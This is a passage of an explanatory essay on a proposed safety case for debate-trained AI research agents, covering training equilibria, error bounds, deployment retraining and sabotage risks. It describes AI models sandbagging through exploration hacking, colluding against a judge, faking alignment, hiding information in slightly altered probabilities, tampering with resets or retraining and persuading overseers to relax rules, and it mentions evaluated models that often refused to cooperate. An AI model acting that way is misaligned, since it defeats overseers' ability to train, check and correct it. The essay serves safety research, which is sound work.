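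Researchers don't yet know how far these results extend beyond mathematics. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, still lists preventing judge exploitation as an open challenge. The DeepMind team expects conditions to be harder on tasks that involve values or ambiguous evidence, where a judge has less to check a persuasive argument against. Even in mathematics, A at its best got a quarter of new problems wrong. The experiments compared only A's final answers with the answer key, so they can't show how many of those answers A had reason to think were false.

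## The UK AI Security Institute's safety case: from trained debaters to deployed ones

In the experiments with an answer key, researchers could count A's false answers. A developer who deploys a debate-trained system on questions without a key has to infer from what happened in training how often it will be wrong. Other industries set out this kind of reasoning in a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for debate, in which they argue that training has made the system honest enough to trust with certain work. In earlier sketches for AI, the argument was that a system was incapable of serious harm or that its developers could contain it.

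The system is an agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. Developers send a question to a data centre with no outside connection. The agent works on it for about 12 hours, in place of one or two weeks of human work, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. A second copy of the system talks with researchers but can't run code, and it would need its own version of the argument because its main danger is persuasion. For the agent, Buhl and colleagues concentrate on sabotage, such as a paper with false results. They rest the case on four claims:

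1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small during deployment.
4. The deployment can tolerate the mistakes that remain.

Many details are hypothetical, and some of the evidence doesn't exist yet. Buhl and colleagues call the argument "not strong with current techniques" but think better techniques could make it much stronger.

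### What a flat training curve shows

Neither debater can gain by a small change to its network at a *local* equilibrium, or by a change of any size at a *global* one. The theorem on prover-estimator debate requires a global equilibrium (within a slack of α), but training moves in small steps and may stop at one that is only local.

Suppose A argues in ordinary prose and wins 70% of its debates. It would win 90% if it wrote machine-checked proofs, but only 50% while it was still learning to write them. Every small step towards proofs lowers A's reward, so training keeps A where it is and the reward curve goes flat. If a win pays +1 and a loss pays −1, A could gain 0.4 by switching completely to proofs, so α is at least 0.4.

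Buhl and colleagues propose two pieces of evidence that training has converged: further training brings diminishing returns, and the outputs look roughly reasonable. A commenter on UK AISI's online version of the sketch doubts that improvement will ever visibly stop, because debaters may keep getting better for as long as they train. The developer then has to decide how much remaining improvement is acceptable. For prover-estimator debate with ρ = 4 and d = 3, the earlier example required α to be below about 0.00004. A training curve that averages 10,000 debates at each point has a margin of error of 0.027 by Hoeffding's inequality, almost 700 times as large, so the curve could look flat while the debaters were still far from the required equilibrium.

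A flat curve also doesn't show which claim has failed. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, A's accuracy levelled off below what training on the answer key achieved. The debaters may have stopped short of an equilibrium, or they may have been close to one where some false answers win with that judge.

The step from local to global has the least support. Buhl and colleagues note that computers can quickly solve leader-follower games whose strategies fit in a table, but they call this weak evidence, since nobody can list the strategies of a neural network. Guan and Hou's trouble training small models on prover-estimator debate is another reason for doubt.

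### Strategies that the debaters never try

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes produces. Suppose B's best reply to a certain false argument has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each debate. Over 100,000 debates, it has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once. Training would probably end without rewarding it, and developers could not tell from B's reward that anything was missing.

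This can happen by accident, but a capable model could also cause it on purpose. Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* describes *exploration hacking*, in which an AI gives very low probability to actions that would score well, so that training never samples and reinforces them. A model might do this to hide an ability or to keep training from changing its goals. In debate, B might avoid pointing out a kind of flaw to keep people from learning about it, and A would go on winning with arguments that contain that kind of flaw.

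Buhl and colleagues consider exploration hacking the main reason that training might miss the global equilibrium, but admit that this is "mostly a hunch." They hope to rule it out with an *exploration guarantee*, meaning evidence that the debaters aren't passing up much reward. If B conceals a flaw, it passes up the higher reward it would have earned by pointing the flaw out. This is true whatever B's motive, so the guarantee doesn't require anyone to read the model's intentions. The same reasoning covers two debaters who cooperate against the judge. This reasoning depends on the judge rewarding the truth, since otherwise the debaters might be passing up reward for better manipulation.

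Nobody yet knows how to obtain such a guarantee. Buhl and colleagues suggest training a model to predict how much reward further exploration would yield, or sampling many arguments from a trusted model to see how much reward is possible with more effort. Other suggestions involve examining the network's internals for signs that some missing training data would sharply change its reward.

In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) have since shown that models can resist training in this way, at least when they have been trained to do so. The researchers taught models to underperform on chosen tasks. Reinforcement learning then failed to bring out the hidden ability, while the models kept performing well on related tasks. Monitors that read the models' reasoning or watched their actions could detect the behaviour, and a little training on examples of good work quickly restored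 the ability. Frontier models sometimes reason explicitly about holding back if they have enough information about their training, but the researchers did not find models resisting training this way without being taught to.

### Training B further while A stays fixed

Buhl and colleagues' most concrete proposed test is to freeze A and continue training B against it. If A's reward doesn't fall significantly, they count this as evidence that A was not exploration hacking. The procedure is the same as training a challenger to estimate regret or α.

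As before, a large fall in A's payoff shows that the original pair was far from equilibrium. It doesn't show whether the original B was unable or unwilling to make the winning arguments, but training has to continue either way.

If A's payoff stays at, say, 0.80, the developer learns something about how well A's strategy stands up to attack, but nothing about what other strategies A could use. A might be able to use one that would earn 0.90 against the same B. To look for it, the developer would have to freeze B and train A.

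Freezing A may still be the more useful test for prover-estimator debate. The bound on wrong answers that uses only A's payoff and B's slack doesn't require A to play well, so the main unknown is how far B is from its best response. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, every 0.00004 that B could still gain adds about one percentage point to the bound. A fall in A's payoff that would look insignificant in an ordinary experiment could therefore make the bound vacuous.

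The weakest part of the test is the challenger's exploration. In the safety case, one system plays both sides during training, so the natural challenger is another copy of it. If B avoids a certain kind of argument, the copy will probably avoid it too, and A's reward will stay flat just as it would if A had no weakness. Repeating the test doesn't solve this, because this way of training may never produce the challenger that would find the weakness. If 20 independently chosen challengers all fail, the developer can be 95% confident only that fewer than 14% of challengers trained the same way would succeed.

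The developer could start from a different model that people trust more. But if that model is weaker, it may not know enough to refute A, and Irving's defence of the protocol assumes that both debaters can draw on the same knowledge. Examples of good refutations might also work, as they did for Jang and colleagues. The developer could write some by planting errors in A's arguments, but these examples would cover only errors that people know how to plant.

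In May 2025, the research agenda of UK AISI's alignment team listed whether this test can detect exploration hacking as an open problem. An experiment from September 2026 comes close to testing this. Brown, Kirch and colleagues first trained a critic to accept false answers about health, even when it could identify them as false. They then froze a model that gave false answers to half of a set of questions and trained the critic to catch them. At the start of this second stage, the critic caught 8% of the false health answers. With a judge that never made a mistake, it caught about 74% after 6,380 training steps and was still improving, while a critic without the earlier training had levelled off near 90% much sooner. Recovery was slower with weaker judges.

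Further training can expose missing refutations, but a developer who stops early will underestimate how many there are, and a lenient judge makes the underestimate worse. The critic had eight billion parameters and answered multiple-choice questions. It had a fixed habit and no plan for resisting training, so a more capable model might be harder to expose.

One reader of the online sketch objects that a complete solution would be about as hard as alignment itself. Suppose A knows a secret password that the judge could check. No realistic amount of trial and error would find the password, so a guarantee that covers such cases would amount to making A reveal anything it knows. This is a persuasive objection to a guarantee for every possible strategy, but a developer might need a guarantee only for the strategies that matter on a limited set of tasks. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic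 Underperformance* describes the difficulty of preventing deliberate underperformance as highly uncertain and likely to vary by domain, with easy success in some and little hope in others.

### From equilibrium play to true answers

Suppose the debaters have reached a global equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues can't compare the agent's answers with the truth, so they compare them with the answers of an imaginary process, *M*. M generates every possible argument and counterargument, and a judge, or a model of one, rules at the end of every branch. If each claim has 99 sub-claims and the debate goes three levels deep, M needs 970,299 rulings to answer one question. A debate follows only one branch, but it can still be evidence of the answer M would give, much as one game of Go between strong players is evidence of which player is better even though it follows only one line of play.

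The argument then has two steps. First, the agent's answers at equilibrium must match the answers M gives when its inputs contain small errors. Second, M's answers must still be true despite those errors. The main threat to the first step is an argument whose flaw neither debater can find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed their theorem, which appeared after the sketch, to address this threat. The second step requires good human verdicts and stable arguments, and Buhl and colleagues leave the space for evidence of stability blank.

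M might also fail even with a perfect judge at every branch. An experienced researcher may correctly sense that a project will fail but be unable to break that judgment into steps that somebody else can check. M would then miss a true answer, which makes the system less useful but not necessarily dangerous. The reader who raised the password example has a more basic doubt about whether anyone knows that such an enormous tree of arguments would converge on the truth. The theorem doesn't resolve this doubt, because it takes the correctness of the final rulings and the rules for combining them as given.

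### A small average error and a chosen set of questions

The agent will also meet questions that differ from those in training. If A itself stays the same, the inequality that limited the growth of the judge's errors applies to A's errors too. Let w be A's wrong-answer rate on the training distribution. If no question becomes more than κ times likelier in deployment, then

**wrong-answer rate in deployment ≤ κ × w.**

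With w = 1% and κ = 20, A could be wrong on up to 20% of deployment questions. At κ = 100, the bound is 100%, so it rules nothing out.

κ can be large even if every deployment question also occurs in training. Suppose questions about computer memory make up 5% of the training distribution, and a team uses the agent for nothing else. Each of those questions is now 20 times likelier, so an average wrong-answer rate of 1% allows a rate of 20% for this team. If the team's topic made up only 1% of training, A could be wrong about every question on it and still meet the average.

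κ is infinite for a question that could never have come up in training, but the bound is still useful if such questions are rare. If 5% of deployment questions are entirely new and the rest follow the training distribution, A is wrong on at most 5% + 0.95 × 1%, or about 6%.

A developer can compare how common each topic is in training and deployment, but this gives only a lower limit on κ, because the mix of questions within a topic may have changed too. The agent also influences κ, because each action it takes in the data centre determines what it has to decide next. It could therefore steer its work towards cases where debate fails to catch it. UK AISI's agenda points out that learning theory treats the remaining failures as random, while in the worst case for safety the model controls where they occur.

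Brown and colleagues show that debate training can restore a model's accuracy much more slowly on some topics than on others. In their second experiment, they took a model that answered everything incorrectly and trained two copies of it through debate. They instructed the debaters to keep underperforming on health questions, which made up about 14% of training. Accuracy on other topics recovered towards the original model's level, but accuracy on health recovered much more slowly, and longer debates slowed it further. When the team trained only on other topics, health answers barely improved. Without the instructions, the improvement carried over to health almost completely.

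The debaters weren't skilful at holding back, and the judge often penalised them for trying. Brown and colleagues think the health questions prompted a different line of reasoning, so what the model had learned elsewhere no longer applied. When half of the training questions were about health, both groups recovered at the same rate. A developer could therefore fix the problem by training more on the neglected topic, but would have to know which topic that is. If a group makes up 14% of the questions, its wrong-answer rate could be as high as 36% even when the average across all questions is 5%.

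### Retraining during deployment

Buhl and colleagues deal with new questions by continuing to train the models during deployment. The developer uses other debates to check each answer and action, and retrains the models on the results after every k decisions. The agent therefore keeps facing the same incentives as in training, on the questions it meets in deployment. This matters most if the agent has only pretended to accept its training and would behave differently once it believed that training was over.

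The agent can make up to k bad decisions before the developer retrains it, so Buhl and colleagues restrict the safety case to *low-stakes* settings. A setting is low-stakes if L × k is small compared with everything at stake, where L is the most damage one decision can do. (They write ρ for L, but here ρ already stands for stability.) For example, if a bad decision wastes at most $1,000 of computing time and the developer retrains every 100 decisions, the agent can waste at most $100,000 between updates. For a project worth $100 million, this is a small loss. If one decision could leak the model, no realistic k would make the setting low-stakes.

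If the training reward is perfect, the agent's total loss over T decisions, compared with an ideal agent, grows in proportion to L × k × √T. If we ignore the constant factor, the loss per decision in the example is $100 after a million decisions and $10 after 100 million. A debate judge isn't perfect, so Buhl and colleagues add a term, L × ε′ × T, where ε′ is the share of mistakes that remain at equilibrium. If ε′ is 1%, this adds $10 to the loss per decision, however long the agent runs. Retraining can correct errors caused by changes in the questions, but not errors that go undetected in debate.

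Each update also produces a new agent, so a bound measured on the old agent's debates no longer applies, nor does a test of that agent against challengers. The developer would have to repeat the measurements or rely on a theorem about the training process, and no such theorem exists for neural networks.

New questions may also be hard for the judge. When a reader raised this, UK AISI replied that it was looking for protocols that report uncertainty if debates drift too far from questions that people usually judge well. It acknowledged that if too many important questions fall outside that range, the protocol won't be competitive with less careful methods.

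The final paper gets an extra check because it's the main thing that leaves the data centre. A version of the model trained to check papers debates the final paper n times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. If a false paper had an independent 50% chance of passing each debate, only about one in 1,000 would pass all ten of ten debates. But if half of all false papers contained a flaw that the judge never notices and the other half always failed, 50% would pass however many debates the developers ran.

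### Rare errors that work together

The last claim is that the remaining errors can't add up to a disaster. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as possible, because nobody can tell which errors debate will miss. They then argue that effective sabotage requires at least Z bad actions, such as faking data or planting a bug, and that the agent's error rate is too low for it to take Z bad actions in one run.

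They call this calculation straightforward, but it depends on how the errors are spread. Suppose a run contains 1,000 actions, the error rate is 1% and sabotage requires 30 bad actions. On average a run has ten, which seems safe. The following two patterns both have that average:

| How errors occur | Bad actions | Chance that a run has at least 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | About 10 in most runs | 1 in 5 million |
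| Together | 30 in every third run, none in the others | 1 in 3 |

No pattern of errors with the same average can raise the chance above one in three, because a third of the runs with 30 bad actions each would account for all the errors. The error rate would have to be below 0.003% to keep the chance below one in 1,000 without assuming anything about the pattern. A guarantee that the error rate stays at 1% within every run would be enough, since ten bad actions are too few, but the theorems on debate training bound only an average.

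Resetting the data centre after each run is meant to stop the agent from continuing a plan across runs. Buhl and colleagues note that the agent might interfere with the reset. Copies of the agent could also act on the same plan without communicating, because each may reason its way to it.

Some sabotage might need no false statements. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that debates about whether a paper is true may miss claims that are accurate but misleading. Holland and colleagues analyse a protocol in which A states a probability at each step and loses a challenge only if the number is off by more than a set tolerance. A can therefore alter each number slightly to convey information about an unrelated matter and still win. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of steps, even though the verdict is correct. Holland and colleagues propose checking for small discrepancies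 that persist over many steps, which limits this freedom without removing it. UK AISI's agenda suggests making a model choose at random among equally good answers so that it can't use the choice for its own ends, but lists this as an unsolved problem.

There is some direct evidence on whether current systems attempt sabotage. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four frontier models as coding assistants inside an AI company and found no confirmed case of research sabotage, though two frequently refused to cooperate. The results show only how those models behaved in the tests, and newer models have since replaced one of them, Claude Opus 4.5. They can't put a limit on what a more capable agent would do if it had a reason to hide its behaviour.

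UK AISI agreed that tolerance of errors is the weakest of the four claims. It singled out the risk that the deployment rules fail because the agent persuades people to relax them or tampers with its own retraining. The four claims also can't support a high-stakes deployment, where one bad action could do great harm before any retraining. For such deployments, Buhl and colleagues suggested debating each proposed action before the agent takes it. This would avoid the wait for retraining, but the agent would still take any harmful action that the judge mistakes for a good one.
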